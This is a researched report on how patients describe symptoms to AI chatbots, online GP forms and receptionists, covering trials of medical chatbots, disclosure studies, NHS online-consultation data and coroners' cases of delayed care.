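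The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, played the patients. In the late summer and autumn of 2024, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the NHS website. Participants did up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario they chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind.

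When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios with no person involved, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If about a third of chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group did. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

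### Where the facts went missing

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often each chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant | Right course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

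Some of the drop between the first two columns may come from differences in the questions rather than from missing facts. The researchers asked the models directly for conditions, while participants asked whatever they liked. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress.

But missing facts clearly played a part. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked, and the other nine never did. One participant given the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Another seems to have withheld facts to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right.

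In a study by Bean and colleagues, two people described the same case, a bleed on the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed, so what Bean and colleagues present as inconsistency was partly due to missing information. The advice to the first person was still poor judgement, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis, however it began.

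Even more correct suggestions were lost after the chatbots made them. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

That loss matters less to a clinic than to someone seeking advice at home. An online request form or an AI phone receptionist sends its record to staff, so it makes little difference if the patient overlooks a correct suggestion. But if the patient never mentions the sudden onset, nobody at the clinic will know about it either.

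### Weaknesses of the trial

Bean and colleagues also tested whether simulated patients could replace real participants, using GPT-4o to play the patients ten times for each model and scenario. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios people would get right, and for naming conditions they didn't predict it at all. The models' scores on medical exam questions didn't predict people's results either. A clinic that tested its intake software on simulated patients could therefore miss the cases that real patients get wrong.

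The participants were acting, though, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache has more reason to describe it properly. But the participants had every fact in writing, without pain or fear to distract them, and many still left out the important ones. It's hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

The models in the trial are also well out of date, but a GP who worked on it says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The ChatGPT Health study tested a newer system, but it used written cases, so it can't show whether newer chatbots are better at getting facts out of people.

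A better model still needs the facts. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3, a newer model, on multiple-choice medical questions. Qwen3 answered 86% to 91% of them correctly when it had all the information about the patient, but 58% to 69% when it had only the opening information and could not ask for more. It still got most of them right, but choosing from a list is easier than answering without one.

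The Oxford trial had no group that described the problem to another person, so it can't show whether people leave out more when they describe it to a machine. A German-led experiment, reported in the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), tested this. The researchers had 500 people write reports of an unusual headache and of flu-like symptoms, and led them to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read the reports. Those written for the chatbot were less useful for judging urgency and shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6. The effect also appeared among people who had the symptoms at the time.

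A difference of 27 characters is only about five words. The researchers suspect that people expect a machine to ignore whatever is unusual about them. But the comparison was with a doctor, and patients also hold back from receptionists, so they might not write more for the front desk than for a chatbot.

### Chatbots that ask questions

The Oxford chatbots mostly left participants to decide what to mention. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the chatbot leads the conversation. The researchers, from Google, recruited US users of the Fitbit health app who had real symptoms, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation. Each participant got one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini model. One let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. Two asked the standard questions doctors learn, such as when the problem started, how bad it is and what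 makes it better or worse. The other two chose their own questions.

Participants later reported any diagnosis a clinician had given them, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's five suggestions. Versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. Accuracy did not differ significantly between asking the standard questions (77.5%) and letting the chatbot choose its own (72.1%). A simple program with a good list of questions may therefore recover much of what patients leave out, and NHS England gives practices a fairly similar list.

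Three family doctors also read 517 of the conversations and suggested diagnoses. The chatbot's suggestions had 2.56 times the odds of including the right diagnosis. But the doctors had to work from the chatbot's interviews, and Breda and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors might have learned other things if they had asked the questions.

These results leave out many of the people a clinic should worry about. Only 1,228 participants supplied a usable diagnosis, and 5% of all participants were 70 or older. The researchers also dropped conversations that contained too little to assess, so people who told the chatbot almost nothing don't count against its accuracy. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee the right urgency. The Oxford models nearly always named a relevant condition but chose the right course of action only slightly more than half the time.

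Another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions that took people through structured steps. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated the structured versions as more comprehensive and about as safe. Participants also felt better prepared, but they reported this right after the chat, before they could know whether it had improved the visit.

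Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) came closer to real intake in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients with urgent-care appointments typed answers to AMIE, a Google system that takes a medical history, up to five days before their appointments. A doctor watched every conversation by video. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments. The doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up in three, once to clarify symptoms and rule out a possible emergency.

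The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE collected more than a receptionist or a paper form would have. The patients were also easier than average. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded people with mental health complaints, people whose main language wasn't English and people who had only a mobile phone. Over half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but about half of the participants were under 50. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read the patient's conversation with AMIE or its summary.

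Two patients in the study also wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit on the clinic's record. One raised pregnancy and the other mental health, and the researchers had to withdraw both because the study excluded those subjects. The patients may have hidden the reason from the staff, or the staff may have recorded it wrongly. Two of the 114 people who started are too few to show much, but other researchers have spent decades testing whether people tell a computer what they won't tell a person.

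### Partner violence and other things people hide

Most of that research concerns violence by a partner, which many victims don't report because of shame or fear. The largest gap comes from the Crime Survey for England and Wales. *Mainstreaming domestic and gender-based violence into sociology and the criminology of violence* compares two parts of the 2011/12 survey. In one part, interviewers asked people about violence face to face, and in the other, people typed their answers into a laptop. The typed answers implied 702,000 victims of domestic violence, 3.8 times the 185,000 implied by the interviews. The ratio was 4.7 for men and 3.4 for women, though the figure for men is based on very few cases. The questions in the two parts differed slightly, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

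Results from randomised trials in clinics are less dramatic. *Approaches to screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings* (MacMillan et al., 2006) compared three ways of asking women about partner violence at emergency departments, family practices and women's health clinics in Ontario. Depending on the clinic day or shift, a doctor or nurse asked the questions, or the women filled in a questionnaire on paper or on a computer. Of 2,602 eligible women, 141 refused to take part. The magazine Patient Care reports that the team found no increase in detection with the computer.

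Reviewers who pooled the trials disagree. *A Comparison of the Types of Screening Tool Administration Methods* (2015) concludes that women disclose more to a computer than to an interviewer or on paper. But the odds of disclosure were only 1.23 times as high on a computer as on paper, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.64, so the two may not differ. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, also compared the methods and did not find one better than another.

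*Effectiveness of ICT-based intimate partner violence interventions* describes a study that helps explain why averages can be close. In it, 250 women answered questions both on a computer and from a health professional. Of these, 85 (34%) disclosed violence on the computer and 67 (27%) disclosed it to the professional. Sixty disclosed it both ways, so about 25 disclosed it only on the computer and seven only to the professional. Either method alone would have missed some of the women who disclosed violence.

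In *Effect of face-to-face interview versus computer-assisted self-interview on disclosure* (Fincher, 2013), African American women at clinics run by an American food programme for low-income mothers and young children were less likely to report violence to a computer than to an interviewer. Fincher notes that poverty, past discrimination and a lack of social support may make these women especially unlikely to report violence. If so, an interviewer who gains their trust may matter more to them than privacy.

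Research on other sensitive subjects is similarly mixed. *Effect of data-collection method on reporting of common mental disorder symptoms* covered 1,240 health workers in Zimbabwe, who used either a tablet with headphones or a paper form that they handed back to staff. Of those using the tablet, 19.4% reported symptoms that pointed to a common mental disorder, compared with 14.1% of those using paper. The study didn't test talking to a person, but people who fill in a form at a front desk also have to hand it to somebody.

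What people disclose about their sexual behaviour seems to depend on who is asking and why. *Using Qualitative Methods to Validate and Contextualize Quantitative Findings* cites a study in Malawi in which teenage girls were more likely to say they had had sex when a nurse asked before testing them for infections than when an interviewer or a computer asked. They may have expected the test to reveal it anyway, or the nurse may have had an obvious reason to ask. *Increasing disclosure of school-related gender-based violence* describes three studies of children and young people. One found no difference between interview, phone, paper and an automated phone system, while in the other two, more anonymous methods produced more reports of sexual violence.

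None of these trials tested a receptionist. The people asking the questions were mostly doctors, nurses and trained interviewers, and MacMillan and colleagues, in Ontario, accepted only women whom staff could see alone. A patient at a front desk has less privacy and talks to someone less qualified, so a computer would probably have a bigger advantage there than it had in Ontario.

### What a follow-up question adds

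The disclosure experiments seem to contradict the Oxford trial, but the machines did different things. The screening computers asked women directly about violence, and the women only had to choose an answer, while the Oxford chatbots mostly left people to work out what was worth mentioning. People leave out different things in these two situations.

When a machine doesn't ask questions, patients mostly leave out facts they don't know are important, such as when a pain started or how often it comes. They will usually supply these if asked. With a person, some patients hold back things they know matter because they are ashamed or afraid to reveal them, including violence, mental illness and some sexual behaviour. The evidence that a machine helps patients disclose these things is weaker, because the randomised trials disagree and some people prefer to tell a professional.

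A receptionist's follow-up questions therefore help most with ordinary facts, such as how long a cough has lasted and whether it is getting worse. Software can ask these questions too, and Breda and colleagues got much of the benefit simply by instructing a chatbot to ask. But the chatbots that Hua and colleagues tested usually gave advice first, so before buying software, a clinic should check that it asks questions.

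Receptionists may still have an advantage when the patient doesn't know the answer. The man with the cough has got used to his breathing, so he might tell a chatbot that he isn't short of breath, and he would probably tell a receptionist the same. But if she hears him stop mid-sentence, she can ask again or put him through to a doctor despite his answer. Nobody in these experiments could have heard such a pause, because the patients typed.

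A receptionist's question could make patients less willing to disclose facts they tend to hide, especially if other people in the waiting room can hear the answer. A private screen that asks directly is probably better for many patients, as long as they can also choose to speak to someone. Asking is only useful if staff act on a "yes", and Cochrane found no increase in referrals from screening, though only two studies had measured them in the same way. A woman who fills in a form at home may also have her partner reading over her shoulder, which the Ontario trial protected against.

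## Use of patient portals and online request forms in practice

Outside experiments, patients write to a clinic because they want something from it, and they decide what to mention. Researchers have studied what people send through portals and online request forms and what clinics do with it, but people who never write are harder to study.

### Urgent symptoms in a slow inbox

Clinics usually set up portal messages for matters that can wait. *The Rules of Engagement* describes the portal of a large academic medical centre in the American Midwest. Patients who open the message screen see a notice that messages are for non-urgent matters only, that a reply takes 24 to 48 hours, and that they should call 911 in an emergency.

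The clinic has in effect given the first triage decision to the patient. Receptionists in Birmingham under-triaged nearly a third of simulated strokes, and most patients have no more training than they did. An early study, *Patient-generated secure messages and eVisits on a patient portal* (North, Crane and colleagues, 2013), examined whether patients follow the rule that portals are for non-urgent problems. Over 75% did, according to a later review, *Patient and Provider Attitudes Toward the Use of Patient Portals*, but some wrote about high-risk symptoms such as chest pain.

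People can misuse a message box in harmless ways, so the figure doesn't mean a quarter of the patients were in danger. But even very rare emergencies require staff to read every message promptly. If a clinic gets 100 messages each weekday and one a week mentions chest pain, staff have to read 500 to find it. The review's summary of the study calls for clinics to monitor messages around the clock.

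Patients also expect faster answers than official recommendations call for. *Patients' Use of e-Consultations as an Alternative to Other General Practitioner Services* surveyed 13,011 Norwegians who had sent their GP a written consultation. The recommendations give the GP five days to reply, but 68.7% of the patients expected an answer within 24 hours. Most were writing about something routine, such as a sick note or a problem the GP already knew about, but 23.2% had a new health problem, and 14% were very worried.

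In *The Impact and Wider Implications of Remote Consultations for General Practice*, Norwegian GPs described feeling drawn to their inboxes, even when away from work, in case something urgent had arrived. One GP recalled a patient who began sending messages about suicidal thoughts while the GP was away. The messages contained everything the practice needed to know, but nobody could act on them until someone opened them. A receptionist who took a call like that could have gone to find another doctor.

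There is little evidence on what slow replies do to patients' health. *Capturing the Impact of Patient Portals Based on the Quadruple Aim*, a review, describes one relevant study, in which patients who sent more than two messages and got answers to fewer than 75% of them had significantly more hospital readmissions and emergency visits over the next 90 days. Unanswered messages may have caused some of these, but sicker patients also write more, and a clinic that leaves messages unanswered may be struggling in other ways. Another study in the review found that phone calls increased along with portal messages, although the researchers had expected calls to fall.

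### More than nine million requests a month

Patients in England sent general practices 9.5 million requests through online forms in July 2026, of which 6.1 million were clinical, according to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026). That is about 1,580 for each practice that received any, or roughly 70 per weekday. At two minutes each, reading them would take a practice's staff more than two hours a day.

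The true number is higher, because three software suppliers sent incomplete data for July and some send none. These gaps also make growth hard to measure. *Online NHS consultation requests soar* (Government Technology) reports a total of 6.5 million in September 2025, the month before practices had to keep their forms open all day. In *Online requests to GP practices rise steeply* (Pulse, 2026), Steve Taylor of the Doctors' Association says better data collection may explain some of the increase.

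Officially, the all-day rule covers only non-urgent appointment requests, medication queries and administrative requests. But patients can type anything into a form, and the practice must deal with urgent requests on the same day, so somebody has to read the supposedly non-urgent requests to find any that are urgent.

The 2026/27 contract also bans practices from capping the number of online requests during working hours. NHS England's reason is that online access should have "the same parity as telephone and walk-in access", according to HTN's *Primary Care News* (2026). But phone queues limit demand because callers far back in the queue may hang up. Online forms have no such limit, so unread requests build up in a queue that patients can't see.

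Practices disagree about whether the change has helped. A Sheffield practice manager said in Digital Health's *Online GP consultation submissions rise to 6.5m a month* that online requests had "obliterated the 8am rush". David Wrigley of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, told Pulse that he now has at least 25% fewer face-to-face appointments. Both were describing their own workplaces. *Online Consultations in English General Practice*, amcunningham's independent analysis of official data from about 6,000 practices, found that both could be partly right. The early phone rush eased, but total morning demand rose and patients were markedly less satisfied. However, practices that were already struggling may have relied more on forms, so the forms may not have caused the dissatisfaction.

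Software that sorts requests by urgency could help staff manage the backlog. As long as staff still read every request, the software only changes the order, so a false alarm wastes a few minutes while a correct one could save hours. The registered English study of AI sorting compares practices before and after they switch it on, but the number of requests also changes with the season and with new rules, and these effects may be hard to separate from the software's. Even if recognised emergencies were handled faster, that wouldn't show how many urgent requests went unrecognised.

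### Having to make a case in writing

Sociologists use the word candidacy for the way a patient and a health service settle whether the patient is a suitable case for care. Dakin and colleagues applied the idea to online access. *How do digital access and remote consultations in primary care impact patients* reports their finding that patients have to create a "digital facsimile", a written version of themselves that conveys what is wrong, how serious it is and how it is changing. Staff triage the facsimile, and the patient's chance of an in-person appointment depends on it.

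This gives an advantage to people who write well or know what doctors look for. A retired nurse with the same cough might write that it's getting worse and she can't finish a sentence, and be seen that day. Callers also have to make a case, and Pope and colleagues saw receptionists demand more evidence as the appointment slots filled. But a receptionist can ask a confused caller another question straight away, whereas someone who sends a vague form has to hope that somebody rings back.

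Even so, some patients prefer writing. In interviews for *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, patients and staff said that forms helped people who are deaf, housebound or caring for someone else, and some patients felt they expressed themselves better in writing. Others found set questions laborious. Patients given an empty box were sometimes unsure what to write because they didn't know who would read it, and one spent a long time on the wording for that reason. In the German experiment, people wrote less when they thought a chatbot would read their message, so it might help if practices told patients who reads the form.

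Forms can be especially discouraging for people with mental health problems. Some practices interviewed for *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions* made patients fill in a form before they could book or speak to a clinician. One young woman rang her practice for help and was told to submit another form, which she described as "pushing you away". Practitioners in a very deprived area said their website didn't display the form clearly, perhaps to reduce inappropriate requests. A practice can therefore receive few online requests because its form is hard to find.

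How a practice handles a patient's request may also affect that patient's next one. *Patient experiences of an online consultation system* advises staff to acknowledge requests quickly, read them before ringing, avoid asking patients to repeat themselves and tell them the outcome. The researchers expect patients treated this way to provide more detail next time.

The largest study of patients' opinions, *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care* (Ge and Clarke, 2024), compares two types of form using 287,194 responses to the 2022 national survey of GP patients. In one group of practices, patients filled in a long form that mixed set questions with free text. In the other, they wrote a short message, and the practice handled all requests through a single process.

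Patients at practices that used the long form heavily had about 20% lower odds of reporting a good overall experience than patients at practices that used it lightly. They also had 25% lower odds of a good experience making an appointment and 19% lower odds of seeing the GP they preferred. The trends went the other way for the short form. Heavy use of either form was associated with a smaller gap in patient experience between practices with the most and the fewest white patients, by 2.7 percentage points for the long form and 6.4 points for the short one.

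These findings are only limited evidence that practices should use an empty text box. Only 170 practices had the short form, compared with 2,423 that had the long one, and the short form came with its own way of organising the work, so Ge and Clarke can't tell whether patients liked the form or the way staff dealt with it. Patients also can't easily judge safety, since they may not know what a short message has left out. A practice could let them write freely and then ask about anything missing.

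### A chatbot for talking-therapy referrals

The best evidence in favour of automated intake comes from Limbic Access, a chatbot on some of the websites of NHS Talking Therapies, England's service for people with anxiety and depression. Patients can refer themselves to the service, and the chatbot collects their contact details, checks whether they are eligible and goes through standard questionnaires about their symptoms. It attaches the answers to the referral record for a clinician to use at the assessment.

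Habicht and colleagues published a study of the chatbot's effects in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* describes the design. The researchers matched 14 services that had introduced the chatbot with 14 that hadn't. The comparison services had similar referral numbers, recovery rates and waiting times, and all of them took self-referrals through an ordinary online form. The researchers compared referrals in the three months before each launch with those in the three months after, covering about 129,400 patients in total.

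| Patients | Change at services with the chatbot | Change at comparison services |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,690 to 36,070 (up 17.5%) | 30,425 to 32,240 (up 6%) |
| Asian and Asian British | Up 39% | Up 8% |
| Black and Black British | Up 40% | Up 4% |
| Non-binary | Up 179% | Down 5% |

The published overall increase of 15% seems to come from dividing the increase by the later total instead of the earlier one. The chatbot services had about 3,500 more referrals than they would have had if they had grown only as fast as the others, or about 85 extra per service each month.

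The increase among minority groups is unlikely to be due to chance. *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment*, a 2026 assessment for the NHS by Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, compares the change at the two sets of services. The odds ratios are 1.29 for Asian patients, 1.35 for Black patients and 2.95 for non-binary patients, and all three margins of error exclude 1. The margin for non-binary patients ranges from about 2 to 4, probably because there were few of them. Waiting times didn't change significantly compared with the other services, and clinicians didn't carry out fewer assessments.

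It is less clear why the chatbot had this effect. The researchers analysed 42,332 comments patients left at the end of their referrals. Patients from gender minorities were more likely than others to mention the absence of a human, and Asian and Black patients were more likely than white patients to say they had realised they needed treatment. But Sin (2024) pointed out in a commentary on the study, *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, that the ordinary form had no human either. Privacy alone therefore can't explain why the chatbot did better. Sin suggests that the chatbot seemed to keep people company through a long list of questions, and that many might have given up without its encouragement. People who gave up wouldn't have left a comment.

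The study shows that a chatbot beat a form, but because of how the researchers chose the comparison services, it doesn't show that a chatbot would beat a receptionist who takes the details over the phone. The services also weren't randomly assigned, so some of the effect may come from other changes a service made when it bought a chatbot, such as redesigning its website or advertising more. Three months is too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

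The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*, which uses the service's former name, found that many ethnic minority groups in South London were less likely than White British people to refer themselves. A 40% increase from a low base may still leave a gap. Anonymity seems to matter to some people, as bisexual and gender-minority patients said in interviews for *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*.

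No independent team appears to have repeated the study. When Fleeman and colleagues searched in December 2024, they found only two peer-reviewed studies comparing a chatbot with another way of referring people. Both were about Limbic, and only one measured referrals. The other, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, discloses that some of its authors developed and sold the product. It found that clinicians' assessments were 12.7 minutes shorter after a chatbot referral.

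Fleeman and colleagues found no evidence on whether the information the chatbot collects is accurate. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, noted in its *Committee discussion* that most of the evidence came from the companies or from authors with ties to them. It didn't think this invalidated the findings, but wanted independent research. Its 2025 guidance, *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information*, allows services to use Limbic and a rival product while more evidence is collected. By then about 40% of Talking Therapies services were using Limbic, according to NICE's *Information about the technologies*. Repeating the studies independently will get harder as fewer services without these tools remain for comparison.

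The study also covers only the early part of a patient's care. Sin asks what happened to the extra patients after they were referred. Clinical experts told NICE that the most important measure now is how many people have an assessment and then a course of treatment, currently about 670,000 a year. If a service has no more therapists than before, extra referrals may only move the wait to a later stage of care, and this might take more than three months to appear in waiting times.

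### People who never send anything

Usage records count messages, so a high total may come from a small number of patients. In July 2026, English practices received 151 online requests for every 1,000 registered patients. That could mean 151 people wrote once, or 30 people wrote about five times each. A summary by EMBS, an engineering society, describes a study of a Boston hospital's portal between 2001 and 2010, in which only 36.9% of the more than 49,500 enrolled patients ever sent a doctor a message. At the Midwestern centre, portal users were disproportionately female, white and between 36 and 54.

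Surveys can reach people who don't use the software. Atherton and Abel (2024), in *Investigating Patient Use and Experience of Online Appointment Booking in Primary Care*, analysed 1.3 million responses from English patients in 2018 and 2019. About 45% knew that they could book online, and 15.6% had done it. Use dropped substantially after the age of 75 and was lower in poorer areas, partly because patients there tended to be registered with practices where few people booked online. Patients with long-term conditions, however, had 1.65 times the odds of booking online, and those interviewed found it useful for routine appointments. Poor health therefore doesn't mean that a patient can't or won't use a portal.

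Help with online services often doesn't reach the people who need it most. For *Exploring How Patients Are Supported to Use Online Services in Primary Care*, Winder and Abel (2024) sent questionnaires to 12,822 patients at 62 practices. Only 13% of those who answered had received help. The odds of having received it were about a twelfth as high for patients aged 85 and over as for those aged 55 to 64. People whose first language wasn't English were more likely to have had help, but fewer than a quarter of patients returned the questionnaire, and those who struggle to read English may have been less likely to respond.

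Staff worry that digital services will fail patients whom surveys also tend to miss. Health workers interviewed for *Balancing benefits and barriers* said that digital consultations don't suit older people who need an interpreter or have cognitive disabilities. In *National survey of older people's community mental health teams in England*, some teams feared that services now remote by default, including Talking Therapies, could exclude people without the technology. NICE heard that people with low motivation may abandon a chatbot before finishing the referral. Low motivation is a common symptom of depression, so the illness itself may keep people from treatment. NICE also heard that victims of domestic violence may avoid digital services because they worry about confidentiality.

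Some people who stay offline are able to go online. *Non-use of Digital Health Consultations Among Swedish Elderly Living in the Countryside* found that older people who hadn't used digital consultations were mostly positive about them. Their main objection was that private companies profited from the consultations, and most would have considered using a service run by their own health centre. A clinic that assumed these people lacked skills might offer them computer lessons they didn't need.

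Some patients don't use online forms, which also distorts comparisons between people who write and people who phone. If patients comfortable online move to the form, the remaining callers will be older, more confused or less fluent on average. They may have worse outcomes even if receptionists handle their calls well, which would make the form look safer than it is.

A better study would start with patients who came to harm. Researchers could take everyone on a practice's list who had an emergency hospital admission, then look back over the previous week for phone calls, forms and visits to the desk. Phone systems can log callers who hang up, and websites can log forms that patients start but don't send. To learn about people who tried neither, researchers would have to ask them or their families.

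## Complaints and incidents involving online forms and AI phone receptionists

In England, investigators, coroners and patient watchdogs have traced what went wrong for some patients who came to harm, or gave up, after contacting a practice. Their accounts show step by step how a mistake happens, which surveys and accuracy tests can't. They don't show how often mistakes happen, because nobody compares them with the requests that went well or the mistakes that nobody noticed.

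### A second form without the patient's history

HSSIB's 2024 report on online forms describes a woman who went to her practice with a skin problem that she feared was cancer. Staff told her to fill in the online form, where she mentioned that she had had skin cancer before. Administrative staff sorted the request the next day, and a GP rang her and referred her to a skin clinic. The referral was non-urgent, which was right for the type of cancer the GP suspected.

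While the patient waited, her problem got worse and she sent a second form, which described symptoms of a possibly more aggressive cancer but didn't mention her history. The staff assumed that a clinic was already following her up and marked the request as routine. Two weeks later a GP saw her, suspected the aggressive type and referred her urgently. She needed complex surgery, and the delay may have contributed to that, according to HSSIB's *Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools*.

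The missing history was avoidable because the patient had already given it to the practice on the first form. HSSIB did not investigate the case, but the local investigator blamed the form's questions and its links to the patient's other records, among other things. Staff judgement also failed, because the second form contained the worrying symptoms and the staff who read it drew the wrong conclusion. A clinician might well have recognised those symptoms without the history. The same assumption could have delayed her care if she had phoned.

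While observing a practice, HSSIB's investigators saw another patient's request for an appointment fail. At half past nine on a Tuesday, a father walked in to ask for an urgent appointment because he couldn't get through on the phone. He had come home from night work to find his son unwell. The receptionist directed him to the online form, but he said he had already tried it and it had closed. The receptionist then told him that there were no appointments left and that he would have to ring 111.

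The boy's father couldn't give details about him through the online form because the practice had closed it. The receptionist could have asked for them, but HSSIB's account doesn't mention any question about how ill the boy was. The current contract bans practices from capping online requests, which should keep the form open in future, but the ban won't give receptionists more appointments to offer.

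Other patients get through by giving answers that don't fit. In *Ask First app makes it impossible to get an…*, a complaint on the feedback site Care Opinion, a patient says that a receptionist eventually explained which options to choose: "urgent issue", then "ongoing issue", then "other". The receptionist had found a way round a form that didn't suit the case, but this workaround probably isn't recorded. Anyone who follows the advice sends the practice a request labelled urgent, whether or not it is. GPs also told HSSIB that some patients deliberately give inaccurate answers to get the outcome they want. Software that sorted requests by such answers would treat them as more urgent than they are, and improving its judgement wouldn't help.

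### Why there are so few official reports

HSSIB searched the NHS's national database of serious incidents for 2021 to 2023. General practice, where most patient contact with the health service takes place, accounted for 469 of about 50,900 reports, or less than 1%. Only 18 of the 469 involved remote care, which includes phone and video appointments as well as online forms. HSSIB also found seven coroners' reports, on deaths between 2018 and 2023, that raised concerns about remote care or online requests.

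*Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* (Payne and colleagues, 2023), which HSSIB cites, describes safety incidents in remote primary care as "extremely rare". But staff at the practices HSSIB visited gave examples of harm or near misses involving online forms, and acknowledged that they did not always report them. The forms were also still new in some practices, so staff may not have recognised when a form had contributed to an incident.

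HSSIB heard a third explanation, that GPs allow for the forms' weaknesses. Some didn't trust written requests and insisted on seeing or speaking to every patient who sent one. Their caution, like the receptionists' call-backs that Pope and colleagues observed, may be keeping the number of incidents low.

English practices now receive about six million clinical requests a month through online forms. Even if only one in 100,000 led to serious harm, about 60 people would be harmed each month.

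GPs also worried about safeguarding, which means protecting children and adults at risk of abuse or neglect. A form doesn't reveal whether somebody else influenced what the patient wrote, whereas a receptionist on the phone might hear another voice prompting the answers. Some practices add to the risk by telling patients who can't use the form to get a relative, friend or carer to fill it in. HSSIB describes no case in which abuse went unnoticed this way, but an incident database is unlikely to contain one, since staff can't report abuse they didn't notice.

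HSSIB recommended that NHS England evaluate the safety risks of online forms. In its reply, published in HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, NHS England accepted that an evaluation could be important but said it had no funding for one. It had reviewed how it approved one of the products and judged the process robust, but that review checked paperwork, not what happened to patients. It planned to explore ways to have someone do the evaluation by autumn 2025 and to publish new safety standards for health software by autumn 2026, but warned that the government's decision to abolish NHS England might affect these plans.

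### Three deaths

Coroners in England investigate sudden and unexplained deaths. If an inquest reveals a risk that other people will die in the same way, the coroner must write to those who could reduce it, and they must reply. The letters and replies are public, so readers often get two versions of events.

Allan Hamilton emailed his practice in Greater Manchester on 14 November 2023, saying he had breathing difficulties and asking for advice. The practice did not reply until 17 November, when it asked if he still needed an appointment. He died of pneumonia two days later. Mutch (2024), in *Allan Hamilton*, concluded that he would probably not have died when he did if he had seen a doctor on the day he wrote. The practice had no system for tracking such emails and no clear way to sort them by urgency.

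The Pike Practice disputed this account in its *SSP Response to Regulation 28* (2024). It said it had never used email for triage or encouraged patients to report illness that way, that it had a separate online form, and that Hamilton should have rung the emergency services or at least the practice. It admitted staff had missed their own 48-hour deadline by a day. But the automatic reply he would have received, which the practice quoted, promised an answer within 48 hours and pointed him to the online form for appointments without mentioning emergencies. The practice has since added a warning to ring 999 for shortness of breath or chest pain.

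Hamilton had reported his most important symptom by email, but for three days it reached nobody who could act on it. When somebody did read the email, they misjudged it, because a man who writes that he can't breathe properly needs a phone call. No triage software was involved. A program that read emails as they arrived might have helped, since it could have moved this one to the top of the pile within seconds.

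The minister who replied for the Department of Health and Social Care (2024) accepted that giving patients more ways to contact a practice may create more chances for them to "slip through the cracks". NHS England asks practices in its guidance to bring requests together in one place for assessment, but the minister said the guidance doesn't cover how to manage email, which is up to each practice.

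In the second case, a person made the critical decision. Mark Simpson, 59, was waiting to see a heart specialist when he rang NHS 111 in September 2025 and reported about seven hours of chest pain. NHS 111 sent his practice a detailed summary. Wilson (2026), in *Mark Simpson*, found that a member of staff without medical qualifications considered it and decided that no clinician needed to know. Nobody added the summary to his record, so the staff who saw him at two routine appointments over the next month had no way of knowing about the call. He mentioned chest pain at both. He died of heart disease on 22 October.

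The hospital had already mistakenly treated the GP's urgent referral as routine, after a consultant who wasn't fully trained in the process sorted it. Wilson's account therefore can't show that passing on the summary would have saved him, but it closely resembles the skin-cancer case. In both, staff without clinical training read a written account of serious symptoms from someone already waiting for a specialist, and let it wait. As more of intake is done in writing, more of the front desk's work will involve decisions like these.

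In the third case, the mother of a toddler, Hailey Thompson, asked for advice in December 2022 after Hailey developed a rash while taking antibiotics. According to Pulse's *Coroner concerns over large GP provider's use of 'call centres'*, a care navigator (a receptionist who directs patients to the right service) passed the question to a pharmacist. The pharmacist was not competent to advise on children's medicines and replied to say so, but not through the medical records system. Hailey died of sepsis nine days after stopping the antibiotics. The inquest found that the missed review had not contributed to her death.

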